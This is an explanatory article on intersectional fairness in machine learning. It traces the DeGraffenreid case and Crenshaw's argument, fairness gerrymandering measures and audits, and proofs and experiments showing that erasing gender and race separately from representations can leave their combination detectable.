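Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time. Removing 518 directions brings the probe's accuracy for gender within about six points of that level and lowers its accuracy for profession by ten points. Removing the next 200 lowers accuracy for gender by less than six points, but lowers accuracy for profession by another 16. Someone who needs strong protection therefore has to decide how much other information to give up, and the number of categories does not determine how much that should be.

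To erase the three gender classes from word vectors, LEACE removed two of 300 directions. LEOPARD had to remove 175 to bring a nonlinear probe's performance close to chance, and the vectors' score on a word similarity test fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

LEOPARD's projection worked less well for the two dialect labels in DIAL. After it removed 285 of 300 directions, a probe recovered the dialect with 57.2 percent accuracy, and accuracy for the tweet's sentiment fell from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. FaRM, which transforms the space nonlinearly instead of projecting it, lowered dialect accuracy further, to 53.7 percent, and kept sentiment accuracy higher, at 73.9 percent. When a model encodes an attribute nonlinearly, deleting whole directions can remove useful information along with the attribute.

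The paper has no test with more than three categories. LEOPARD adds up the distances between every pair of categories, giving each pair equal weight. There is one distance for two categories, three for three and 21 for seven. If one of seven categories had only three members, six of the 21 distances would depend on those three people, and their chance differences could influence which directions the method removes for everyone.

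## How can a model be fair to each group but not to their combinations?

In 1976 a federal court in Missouri refused to let five Black women sue General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The judge would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, to show how courts can miss discrimination when they consider one attribute at a time. Computer scientists later described the same problem in fairness tests for machine learning models and called it fairness gerrymandering.

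### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The women challenged the company's policy of laying off its newest workers first. The figures below come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the St. Louis plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 154 more between 1970 and 1973, 137 of them in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, the plant cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

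GM had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the district court found no past sex discrimination that the layoffs could perpetuate. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The court told the plaintiffs to join their race claim to another lawsuit about GM's treatment of Black workers in general. In Crenshaw's view, this approach protects Black women only where their experiences match those of white women or Black men.

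She adds that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" also rely on a combination of race and sex, since their employer may treat white women and Black men well. She found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for that reason. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the Missouri judge's reasoning on Black women's claims, although it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds. In 1980 another appeals court ruled that the Civil Rights Act does protect Black women.

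### Half of every race and half of every gender

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model accepts all the Black men and all the white women and rejects everyone else. The table shows the acceptance rates.

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
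| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every Black woman even though an auditor who compares the races, and then the genders, finds no difference. Acceptances of Black men offset these rejections in the comparison by race, and acceptances of white women offset them in the comparison by gender. This is called fairness gerrymandering, after the way politicians draw electoral districts so that the votes inside each one add up to the result they want.

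Error rates can hide the same problem. Suppose that half the people in each of the four groups deserve to be accepted. The false positive rate, the share of undeserving people whom the classifier accepts, is then 50 percent for each race and each gender, but 100 percent for Black men and 0 percent for Black women.

Withholding race and gender from the classifier may not prevent this. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that other information, such as where a person lives, can stand in for a protected attribute.

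### A definition that weights groups by size

Kearns and colleagues define fairness for a whole collection of groups at once. Write D = 1 if the classifier accepts a person and g = 1 if the person belongs to group g. The classifier is fair with tolerance γ if every group in the collection satisfies

Pr(g = 1) × |Pr(D = 1) − Pr(D = 1 | g = 1)| ≤ γ.

The first factor is the group's share of the population. The second is the gap between the overall acceptance rate and the group's own. In the example, women as a whole score 0.5 × 0 = 0, while Black women score

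0.25 × |0.5 − 0| = 0.125.

A second version of the definition compares false positive rates. It replaces the group's share with the share of the population who both belong to the group and should be rejected. Researchers still build on these definitions, for example in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026).

The gap can never be larger than 1, so a group's score can never be larger than its share of the population. With γ = 0.02, a classifier may therefore treat any group below 2 percent in any way at all. The Black women at GM were such a group, at 1.8 percent of the workforce. If D = 1 stands for losing one's job, their score is about

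0.018 × (0.99 − 0.25) = 0.013.

The layoffs would pass the test, even though they cost almost all of these women their jobs.

Kearns and colleagues include the weight because a dataset holds too few members of very small groups to estimate their acceptance rates well. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weight gives the least protection to minorities, who often need it most. In their toy example, a classifier accepts 80 percent of a majority and 10 percent of a minority. If the minority makes up half of the population, its unfairness score is 0.175. If it makes up 1 percent, the score falls to 0.007, even though the classifier still accepts 10 percent of its members.

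Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness, a measure that does not weight groups by size. It compares every pair of full combinations and requires the ratio of their probabilities for each outcome to lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. In the toy example, the larger acceptance rate is 8 times the smaller one, so ε is about 2.1 regardless of the minority's size. The measure extends a US guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a hiring practice harms a group.

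Without the weight, chance matters more. In a group of five people, one extra acceptance raises the rate by 20 percentage points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) offers a compromise that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. Suppose a group's acceptance rate differs from everyone else's by 10 points. The group scores 4 if the confidence interval runs from 4 to 16 points, and 0 if it runs from −5 to 25. This keeps developers from making a model less accurate to fix differences that are only noise. But a very small group will often score 0 even if the model really treats its members worse.

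Black women have faced this problem in court too. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), which Crenshaw also discusses, the judges did not let the plaintiff represent all women, so she could use only statistics about Black women. Black women were only two promotions short of their expected share of supervisors, and the judges did not accept such a small shortfall as evidence of discrimination.

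### Counting the groups

Even a few attributes produce many groups. With four yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can define a group by one, as in "women", or by several, as in "Black women over 60".

| Attributes fixed | Ways to choose them | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| Total | | 80 |

The same total also follows from the three options for each of the four attributes: yes, no or open. These give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, one of which leaves all four attributes open and so describes the whole population.

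The coarse/fine rule applies to decisions too, so if the 16 full combinations all have exactly the same acceptance rate, the other 64 groups have it as well. But the rule does not carry over to a test with a tolerance, because small gaps can add up. Suppose all 16 combinations are the same size, and the classifier accepts 40 percent of people in the eight that consist of women and 60 percent in the eight that consist of men. Each combination scores

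1/16 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006,

which passes with γ = 0.01. Women as a whole score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which fails. An auditor who uses Kearns and colleagues' measure therefore has to check the larger groups as well. Differential fairness avoids this problem because it has no size weight, so a limit on ε for the full combinations also holds for the larger groups.

The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 full combinations, and about 387 million groups if a group can leave some attributes unspecified. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary survey questions with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation produce 2,520 combinations. The paper objects that nobody has explained where to stop. In 1976, the Missouri court likewise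 warned that "permutation and combination" would create ever more protected groups.

The method in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) enforces fairness for each single attribute and for combinations that meet a minimum size. This makes training manageable but leaves the smallest combinations without protection of their own.

### Why checking every group is hard

A computer can easily check 80 groups one by one. With hundreds of millions of groups, or with numerical attributes such as income, an auditor must find the worst-treated group without listing them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. The goal is to find a rule, from a fixed family of simple rules, that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule in the family predicts them perfectly. In an audit, the labels are the classifier's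 decisions, and the rule may use only protected attributes.

In the four-group example, the rule "the classifier rejects Black women and accepts everyone else" is wrong only about white men, so it predicts 75 percent of decisions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It beats guessing because the classifier treats Black women differently. Conversely, any rule that beats guessing picks out people whose acceptance rate differs from the average. If the classifier accepts half of all people, a group with a score of γ yields a rule that is at least 0.5 + γ accurate, and a rule with that accuracy yields a group with a score of at least γ/2.

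Weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for rules that only combine yes-or-no attributes. So under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can find the worst-treated group in every dataset. But common methods such as logistic regression often do well on real data, and the equivalence means that auditors can use them to look for unfair groups. These methods may miss an unfair group, but if they find one, anyone can confirm the result by calculating that group's acceptance rate.

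### The Learner and the Auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier by setting up a game between two algorithms, a Learner and an Auditor. Each round has two steps:

1. The Learner trains a classifier that makes as few errors as possible, with a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far.
2. The Auditor looks at the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far and searches for the group with the highest score. If that score is above γ, the group counts towards the Learner's penalty in the next round.

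The final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision. If both players could always find their best move, one version of the game would provably come close to the most accurate fair model in a manageable number of rounds. The experiments use a simpler version with no guarantee of how quickly it gets there, and the players choose their moves using linear regression, which can miss the best one.

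In the first experiment, a model used data on 1,994 US communities to predict whether each was among the 30 percent with the most violent crime. The 18 protected attributes were mostly racial, such as the percentage of Black residents, the average income of Hispanic residents and the racial makeup of the police. Each group consisted of the communities where a weighted sum of these attributes exceeded some cut-off. The Auditor compared false positive rates, so it searched for groups whose low-crime communities the model labelled high-crime unusually often or unusually rarely.

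A model that predicted low crime everywhere would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The trained models ranged from an error of about 21 percent, with no unfairness that the Auditor could find, to about 12 percent, with a worst unfairness score of 0.025. Removing all the unfairness the Auditor could find therefore cut the improvement over always predicting low crime by about half. A group whose low-crime communities made up a tenth of the dataset would score 0.025 if its false positive rate were 25 percentage points away from the average. Kearns and colleagues measured both error and unfairness on the communities they had used for training, so the results could be worse on new communities.

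The experiment does not show whether fairness on each attribute alone would have been enough. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested this on the same communities and on data about law students' bar exams, pupils' course results and adults' incomes. They trained models to have similar false positive rates across the groups within each attribute, then ran the Auditor, which often found substantial unfairness to combinations. Fairness gerrymandering can therefore arise without anyone designing a classifier to produce it. These results, too, come from the training data.

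### Which groups can demand fairness

A classifier that makes mistakes cannot be fair to every conceivable group, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a group. Fairness to that group would require a perfect classifier.

Kearns and colleagues reply that the groups must come from a limited family defined in advance by protected attributes. "Black women over 60" qualifies, but "everyone the model got wrong" does not. They measure a family's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of people its groups can divide up in every possible way. If a family could divide a whole dataset in every possible way, one of its groups would always match the misclassified people exactly. The weighted-sum groups in the crime experiment have a VC dimension of only 19.

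With a limited family and enough data, every group's score in the sample is close to its score in the population. Leaving out constants, the error is at most about

√((v + w) log m / m),

where v and w are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and the groups, and m is the number of examples. For the crime data this comes to about 0.7, far more than the scores of 0 to 0.025 in the experiment. Real errors are usually much smaller than such worst-case limits, but the formula cannot confirm that the models would be fair to new communities.

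Someone still has to choose which attributes define the subgroups. Kearns and colleagues mention Facebook's rules against hate speech, which ProPublica investigated in 2017. The rules protected groups defined entirely by listed attributes, which included race and sex but not age. They therefore protected white men but not Black children.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed independently, also applies to a whole family of groups. It requires, for example, that if a model gives some members of any one of these groups a 30 percent chance of an outcome, about 30 percent of those members have that outcome.

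All of these requirements concern a model's predictions and decisions, but a model can make equal decisions while treating people differently internally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves two similar loan applicants but counts debt more heavily against one because of that applicant's group. Kearns and colleagues' results do not carry over directly to concept erasure, because an eraser changes representations that many different classifiers may later use. Even so, erasure can also be fair to each group but not to their combinations.

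## Does erasing gender and race separately also erase their combination?

Erasing gender and race one after the other also removes the differences between combinations, such as Black women and white men, if the effects of gender and race on the representation add up. An interaction, meaning any effect beyond that sum, usually remains after both erasures.

### Additive effects and interactions

For people of gender g and race r, the average representation splits into four parts:

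E[X | g, r] = μ + a(g) + b(r) + c(g, r).

Here μ is the average of everybody, a(g) is the effect of gender, b(r) is the effect of race, and c(g, r) is the interaction. If all combinations are equally common, the interaction follows directly from the averages:

c(g, r) = E[X | g, r] − E[X | g] − E[X | r] + μ.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study how language models rate described people. In its example, a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. If the two effects are additive, a Muslim woman's ratings differ from a Hindu man's by 3 points on anxiety and 4 on depression, a Euclidean distance of 5. Many audits would report this as intersectional bias because it is larger than the effect of either attribute alone, even though the attributes don't interact. Erasing gender and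 religion separately would remove the whole difference.

Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Rahul and colleagues take "sum" literally, though they call this a working definition rather than the theory's own.

The formula goes wrong when gender and race are correlated. Suppose 40 percent of the people in a dataset are Black women, 10 percent Black men, 10 percent white women and 40 percent white men. Women have a first coordinate of 1 and men −1, while Black people have a second coordinate of 1 and white people −1, so the effects add up exactly. The average for women is

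0.8 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (1, −1) = (1, 0.6),

and the average for Black people is (0.6, 1). For Black women, the formula then gives

(1, 1) − (1, 0.6) − (0.6, 1) + (0, 0) = (−0.6, −0.6),

an interaction that does not exist. The error arises because most women in this dataset are Black, so the average for women already includes part of the effect of race.

Rahul and colleagues avoid the error by fitting a linear regression with a coefficient for each value of each attribute and no terms for combinations. The interaction is the difference between a subgroup's actual average and the average the regression predicts. In this example the two match for every subgroup, so the interaction is zero. In general, the differences average to zero over each gender and over each race, which matters for one of the proofs below.

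### Four subgroups in three dimensions

Now take four subgroups of equal size, with one axis for each effect. The average first coordinate is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the average second coordinate is 1 for Black people and −1 for white people. Each subgroup's average third coordinate is the product of its first two averages. Within each subgroup, people follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

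| Subgroup | Before | After erasing gender | After erasing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Black men | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| White women | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| White men | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

After both edits, women and men have the same average, and so do Black and white people, so linear guardedness holds for gender and for race. But Black women and white men are still, on average, 2 units away from Black men and white women. A person picked at random has a 25 percent chance of being a Black woman, which rises to 42 percent if their third coordinate is positive.

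Someone who already knows a person's race, for example from an application form, can infer more from the information left after the erasures. Among Black people, women average 1 on the third axis and men average −1, so a cut-off at 0 identifies gender with 84 percent accuracy. The same cut-off is equally accurate among white people, but there women fall mostly below 0 and men mostly above it. Before the erasures, the best linear probe within each race would have reached 92 percent.

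An auditor can easily miss this leak, even with race labels. Adding race as an input to a linear probe does not help, because the probe must give the third coordinate the same weight for everybody, so any gain among Black people is cancelled by a loss among white people. He and colleagues point out the same restriction in their X-ray study, where the linear attacker received the diagnosis as an extra input. In this example, an auditor would find the leak by training a separate probe for each race.

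### A later linear erasure does not undo an earlier one

It is not obvious that gender stays erased while another edit removes race. Suppose the gender eraser has produced vectors X₁ that have zero covariance with every gender label Z. The race eraser turns them into X₂ = AX₁ + b. Adding a constant does not affect a covariance, and multiplying by a matrix multiplies the covariance by the same matrix, so

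Cov(X₂, Z) = A Cov(X₁, Z) = A × 0 = 0.

Gender therefore stays linearly guarded, whatever A and b are.

Erasing gender and race with LEACE gives the same result in either order. In whitened coordinates, each edit is a perpendicular projection, and the later one removes whatever remains of its own directions. Together they delete the directions for gender and race, exactly as a single LEACE edit fitted on both sets of labels at once would. The derivation in *LEACE* allows this joint fit because it does not require each person to have only one label.

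A nonlinear step between the erasures can make gender linearly detectable again. Suppose that after the gender erasure, half of the men sit at 1 on some axis, the other half at −1, and all women at 0. Men and women both average 0. Squaring the coordinate moves every man to 1 and leaves every woman at 0, so a linear probe can now tell them apart perfectly.

The layers of a neural network also transform vectors nonlinearly, so erasing gender at one layer and race at a later one doesn't guarantee that gender is still erased at the later layer. *LEACE* addresses this problem with a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases a concept throughout a network. It fits a new eraser at every layer, using vectors that already reflect the edits at earlier layers.

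### Additive effects disappear completely

Suppose there is no interaction. Both edits are linear, so the subgroup averages still have an additive form afterwards:

m(g, r) = μ′ + a′(g) + b′(r).

For one coordinate of the representation, let m be the average value in a randomly chosen person's gender-race subgroup. After both erasures, this coordinate has zero covariance with every gender label and every race label. The same is true of m, because replacing each person's value with their subgroup's average doesn't change the average for women, men or any race.

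The quantity a′(g) depends only on gender, so it is a weighted sum of gender labels and has zero covariance with m. Likewise, b′(r) is a weighted sum of race labels and has zero covariance with m. The variance of m is therefore

Var(m) = Cov(m, a′ + b′) = Cov(m, a′) + Cov(m, b′) = 0.

A quantity with zero variance is the same for everyone, so all the subgroups in the data have the same average.

This proof holds even when gender and race are correlated. In the correlated example, women average (1, 0.6) and men (−1, −0.6), so a gender eraser deletes the direction (1, 0.6). Within each race, women and men differ by (2, 0), which is not parallel to the deleted direction, so part of the difference remains. If the data vary equally in every direction, women and men of the same race are still 1.03 apart after gender is erased. Erasing race as well deletes the remaining direction and merges all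 four subgroups.

He and colleagues prove a general result about the stage when only one attribute has been erased. If two yes-or-no attributes are correlated, no edit can remove all linear information about one, both overall and within each value of the other, without also removing all linear information about the other. So when gender and race are correlated, erasing gender overall while keeping race always leaves some linear information about gender within at least one race, even if their effects are perfectly additive.

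Perfect correlation causes a different problem. If every woman in the dataset is Black and every man is white, the two existing subgroups differ only along (1, 1), so erasing both attributes deletes only that direction. Black men and white women who use the system later would be at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and they would still be 2.83 apart after erasure.

A single missing combination does less harm. If the dataset lacks only Black men and the other three subgroups have equal averages, then neither gender nor race has a remaining effect, and the average for Black men should match too. This assumes that the two effects add up for Black men, which nobody can check without data on them.

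### An interaction survives unless it lies within the deleted directions

Now allow an interaction. Because it averages to zero over each gender and over each race, it adds nothing to the covariances between the representation and the labels. The directions that the erasers delete therefore depend only on the additive effects, and by the previous proof those effects disappear. If A is the matrix for both edits together, the only differences left between the subgroup averages come from

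A c(g, r).

This is zero for every subgroup only if all the interactions lie within the directions that A deletes.

He and colleagues prove a similar lemma for erasing one attribute. A difference within a subgroup survives unless it lies along the erased direction, even when the two attributes are independent, so balancing the dataset would not remove the problem.

Erasing gender and race separately removes some interactions between them, because those interactions lie within the deleted directions. Suppose white women and men are at 2 and −2 on a gender axis, while Black women and men are at 1 and −1. The gender difference is larger among white people, which is an interaction, but it lies along the same axis for both races, so deleting that axis removes it completely. Separate erasure fails when the difference between Black women and Black men has a different direction from the difference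 between white women and white men, for instance because a model associates the two groups of women with different jobs.

Vectors with hundreds of coordinates have many directions in which information about the combination could survive after gender and race are erased separately. Deleting seven directions out of 768 would barely shorten an interaction vector that pointed in a random direction, although real interactions do not point in random directions.

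Whether the effects of gender and race add up also depends on where in the model someone measures them. Many neural networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with 0. If Black women sit at 2 on some axis, Black men and white women at 0, and white men at −2, the effects are additive. After the step, Black women are still at 2 and everyone else is at 0, so the effects now interact. The same pair of erasers may therefore merge all the subgroups at one layer and fail at the next. Similarly, Rahul and colleagues point out that rounding questionnaire answers to a few categories can create interactions.

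### The price of erasing every combination

The safest solution is to treat each combination as its own category. By the coarse/fine rule, this also protects gender and race on their own. The number of directions to remove follows from the k − 1 rule. With G genders and R races there are G × R combinations, and

GR − 1 = (G − 1) + (R − 1) + (G − 1)(R − 1).

The last term counts the interactions.

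| Categories | For gender | For race | For interactions | Separate erasure | Joint erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 genders, 7 races | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 genders, 7 races | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

These are upper limits, since some directions may coincide. Even 20 directions account for only 2.6 percent of the whitened variance in a vector of 768 numbers. Having too few examples is a more serious obstacle. If 1 percent of people are nonbinary, 1 percent belong to the smallest race group, and the two are unrelated, a dataset of 100,000 people contains about ten people in both groups. By the earlier formula, the estimate of their average would be off by almost 9 whitened units.

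Because LEACE accepts overlapping labels, someone mainly worried about one subgroup can add a yes-or-no label for it, such as "Black woman", to the separate labels for two genders and seven races. This removes at most 8 directions instead of 13. It also protects Black men, because if Black people as a whole and Black women both have the same average as everybody, Black men must have it too. Differences between, say, Asian women and Native American women could remain.

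Adding more attributes further increases the number of directions to erase. Two age groups, two genders and seven races give 28 combinations, and erasing them all can require up to 27 directions. Erasing each attribute separately removes 8 of these. Erasing every pair of attributes jointly removes 21, and the remaining 6 correspond to interactions of all three attributes, such as a difference that appears only for older Black women.

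### Why a perfect nonlinear eraser does not solve the problem

Erasing one attribute at a time can miss the combination, even with an eraser that makes a representation completely independent of an attribute. Such an eraser is stronger than LEACE, which makes only the averages equal.

Let G be 1 for women and −1 for men, and R be 1 for Black people and −1 for white people. All four combinations are equally common. Suppose the representation consists of a single number, the product

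X = G × R.

Among women, X equals R, so it is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Among men, X equals −R, which has the same distribution. X is therefore independent of gender, and by the same argument it is independent of race. No probe of any kind can predict either attribute from X better than chance, so a perfect eraser for either attribute has nothing to remove.

Yet gender and race together determine X exactly. Anyone who knows X and a person's race can calculate the person's gender, because

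X × R = G × R × R = G.

He and colleagues use the same construction to show that perfectly erasing an attribute does not prevent leaks within groups. The third axis in the earlier example is this product plus random scatter.

The construction does not depend on equal numbers. Return to the dataset with 40 percent Black women, 10 percent Black men, 10 percent white women and 40 percent white men. Suppose a feature is present in 60 percent of Black women and white men, but in only 10 percent of Black men and white women. Among all women, its frequency is

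0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%,

and it is also 50 percent among men, among Black people and among white people. The feature is independent of gender and of race, although it is six times as common among Black women as among Black men.

These examples show that erasing gender and race separately isn't guaranteed to erase their combination, but a nonlinear eraser may still do so in practice. In the tests reported in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), the nonlinear eraser FaRM prevented intersectional groups from leaking even when it treated the protected attributes independently. An eraser that changes the representation a lot can remove information about the combination without targeting it.

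### When the leftover affects a decision

Whether an interaction in a representation causes harm depends on the model that uses the vectors. After both erasures, a linear model gives women and men the same average score, and it does the same for Black and white people, because its average score for a group depends only on the group's average representation. Black women's average score can still differ from Black men's if the model gives weight to the leftover axis.

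Suppose a company has hired 50 percent of applicants from each of three subgroups but only 10 percent of Black women. The table shows the average predictions of a linear regression trained on these decisions in the three-dimensional example.

| Subgroup | Past hiring rate | Prediction before erasure | Prediction after erasing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Black men | 50% | 45% | 45% |
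| White women | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| White men | 50% | 45% | 35% |

The erasures halve the gap between Black women and Black men, from 20 points to 10. They also lower the predictions for white men by 10 points, because white men now have the same average representation as Black women. If the company interviews everyone with a prediction above 40 percent, it will interview 16 percent each of Black women and white men, and 84 percent each of Black men and white women. The interview rate is 50 percent for each gender and each race. Kearns and colleagues illustrate fairness gerrymandering with a more extreme version of this pattern. Another linear eraser fitted on the same labels would not help, because the theorem by Holstege and colleagues implies that the predictions would be the same after retraining.

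Now suppose the company has hired 20 percent of Black women, 40 percent of Black men, 40 percent of white women and 60 percent of white men. Black women are again worst off, but the disadvantages of gender and race simply add up. The leftover axis has zero covariance with these decisions, so the regression gives it no weight and predicts 40 percent for everyone. Separate erasure is enough here, even though the representation contains an interaction.

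The regression would give the axis weight if it carried other useful information. For example, if experienced applicants in every subgroup tended to have lower values on the axis, the regression would use it to predict experience. Black women and white men would then lose points, even though the past decisions contained no interaction.

A nonlinear model, or one with separate weights for each race, could use what remains after separate erasure to treat women and men of the same race differently. In an experiment on hospital data in *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), the gap between intersectional groups grew from 0.47 to 0.73 after LEACE erased the attributes one at a time. The researchers also replaced the model's final classifier, which may account for part of the increase.

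## What happened when researchers erased several attributes together?

Few studies have erased several attributes together, and their results conflict. Erasing combinations sometimes made a model fairer across groups than erasing each attribute separately, but in other runs it made no difference or widened the largest gap between groups. Most research still erases one attribute at a time. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of face attributes but erased only one attribute in each pair. The eraser in *MUtE* (2026) handles a single attribute, and the paper lists joint erasure of intersecting attributes as a limitation.

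### Three ways to define the groups

In the most direct test, from 2021, Subramanian and colleagues compared three ways of dividing people into groups. With gender and race each coded as two values, the separate groups are women, men, white people and people of colour. The combined groups are the four combinations, such as white women. The overlapping groups are all eight of these. With four yes-or-no attributes, there are 8 separate, 16 combined and 80 overlapping groups.

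The researchers applied INLP to each set of groups. This method trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights from the vectors, and repeats. They trained one classifier per attribute for separate groups, and one per group for combined and overlapping groups. With 80 groups, each round can remove 80 directions, so after four rounds the edited vectors were nearly useless for the main task, detecting hate speech.

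Subramanian and colleagues therefore changed INLP to delete only one direction per round, the first principal component of all the classifiers' weights. This is roughly the direction the classifiers have most in common. The number of rounds controls how strong the edit is.

This version of INLP probably removes differences in single attributes before differences specific to combinations of attributes. Of the 80 overlapping groups, 54 specify a gender, 36 specify both a gender and a race, and only 16 specify all four attributes. A direction that separates women from men should therefore appear in many more classifiers than one specific to a group such as older Black women in the US. If so, the method removes the differences between small groups only after many rounds.

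The damage from deleting 80 directions per round comes from INLP rather than from joint erasure. By the k − 1 rule, LEACE would remove at most 15 directions for the 16 combinations, and including the 64 larger groups would not raise that limit.

### Results on tweets

The first dataset was the collection of about 33,000 tweets with race labels guessed from profile photos. Besides race, the attributes were gender, age (above the median or not) and location (in the US or not). The classifier was a small recurrent network, a type of language model that was already old in 2021.

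Subramanian and colleagues measured fairness by the true positive rate, the share of hateful tweets that the classifier catches. For each of the 80 groups, they calculated the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate. They allowed each method to lose either 5 or 10 percent of the original F-score, which combines the share of hateful tweets caught with the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. Within that limit, they picked the version of each method with the smallest average gap on one set of tweets and tested it on another.

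They compared INLP with models trained under fairness constraints, which limit how much each group's rate can differ from the overall rate. This training works much like Kearns and colleagues' game between a Learner and an Auditor.

| Method and groups | Average gap, 5% loss | Largest gap, 5% loss | Average gap, 10% loss | Largest gap, 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.102 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
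| INLP, separate | 0.079 | 0.333 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| INLP, combined | 0.083 | 0.312 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| INLP, overlapping | 0.086 | 0.453 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
| Constraints, separate | 0.048 | 0.230 | 0.031 | 0.274 |
| Constraints, combined | 0.063 | 0.254 | 0.043 | 0.172 |
| Constraints, overlapping | 0.059 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.150 |

With a 10 percent loss allowed, INLP with overlapping groups cut the average gap almost in half, while INLP with separate groups cut it by a quarter. With only 5 percent allowed, separate groups gave the smallest average gap of the three INLP versions. The largest gap under overlapping groups rose to 0.453, so the classifier's rate for at least one group was 45 percentage points from the overall rate. INLP runs fewer rounds when less loss is allowed, which would explain this pattern if it reaches the small groups last.

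Chance may also play a part. The largest gap depends on a single group out of 80, and the test set had only about 5,000 tweets, not all of them hateful. The smallest groups may have contained only a few hateful tweets, and the published figures have no margins of error.

Training with constraints gave smaller average gaps than INLP in every comparison. Subramanian and colleagues write that constraints on overlapping groups produced the fairest models, with both the average gap and the largest gap at their smallest. Their figures support this only for the largest gap, since constraints on separate groups gave a smaller average gap at both limits. A practical disadvantage of the constraints is that they apply to one task and require training a model for it, whereas an eraser produces vectors that other people can use for other tasks.

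### Results on biographies

For their second dataset, Subramanian and colleagues used BERT to represent about 20,000 biographies of nurses and surgeons from Bias in Bios. They labelled each person by gender and by whether the person's country was wealthy. They used software to infer the country from the first sentence of each biography, and in a manual check of over 200 biographies, the wealth label was correct 93 percent of the time.

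Here the choice of groups hardly affected INLP's average gap. With a 5 percent loss allowed, the gap was 0.087 for separate groups and 0.090 for both combined and overlapping groups, compared with 0.100 without an edit. Overlapping groups lowered the largest gap the most, from 0.350 to 0.242, but also lowered the F-score from 0.955 to 0.917. Training with constraints reduced the average gap to between 0.041 and 0.065 and barely changed the F-score.

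Subramanian and colleagues conclude that INLP benefits from including combinations of attributes. For the biographies, their evidence is curves of fairness against F-score across many settings, where combined and overlapping groups did better than separate ones. The averages for the selected models do not support this conclusion.

These biographies are difficult for any erasure method. About 90 percent of the surgeons are men and 87 percent of the nurses are women, so removing gender also removes much of the information that distinguishes the professions. Because 97.5 percent of the nurses come from wealthy countries, the rates for nurses from other countries are calculated from few people.

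Neither experiment tested whether a probe could still recover the combinations from the edited vectors. The gap in true positive rates does not show whether that information is still there. The gap may shrink because the classifier has stopped using the information, even if the vectors still contain it. It could also remain after the information is gone if hateful tweets by one group are harder to recognise, for example because they contain fewer slurs.

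### Adding more attributes

In *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues tested the modified INLP on the same tweets, the CelebA photographs and written answers to psychological questionnaires. They also tested three methods that change how the classifier is trained. For each dataset, they added attributes one by one, up to four, and recorded the result for the worst-off combination.

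The fairness methods usually matched or beat an ordinary classifier with one or two attributes, but their advantage mostly disappeared with three or more. On CelebA, the best method improved the worst-off group's result by 0.26 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one attribute but only 0.03 with four. With four attributes, only adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second network can predict the attributes, still beat the ordinary classifier. The worst-off group's result also got worse for every method as attributes were added, which Maheshwari and colleagues explain by the shrinking number of examples per group.

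They also found that a model can look fairer because it has become worse for the groups it treated best, an effect known as levelling down. The clearest example is FairGrad, a method that gives disadvantaged groups more weight in training. On CelebA, it raised the false positive rate from 0.08 to 0.14 for the best-off group and from 0.36 to 0.39 for the worst-off group. Both groups were worse off, yet the score for differential fairness, the ratio-based measure of Foulds and colleagues, improved from 0.36 to 0.34.

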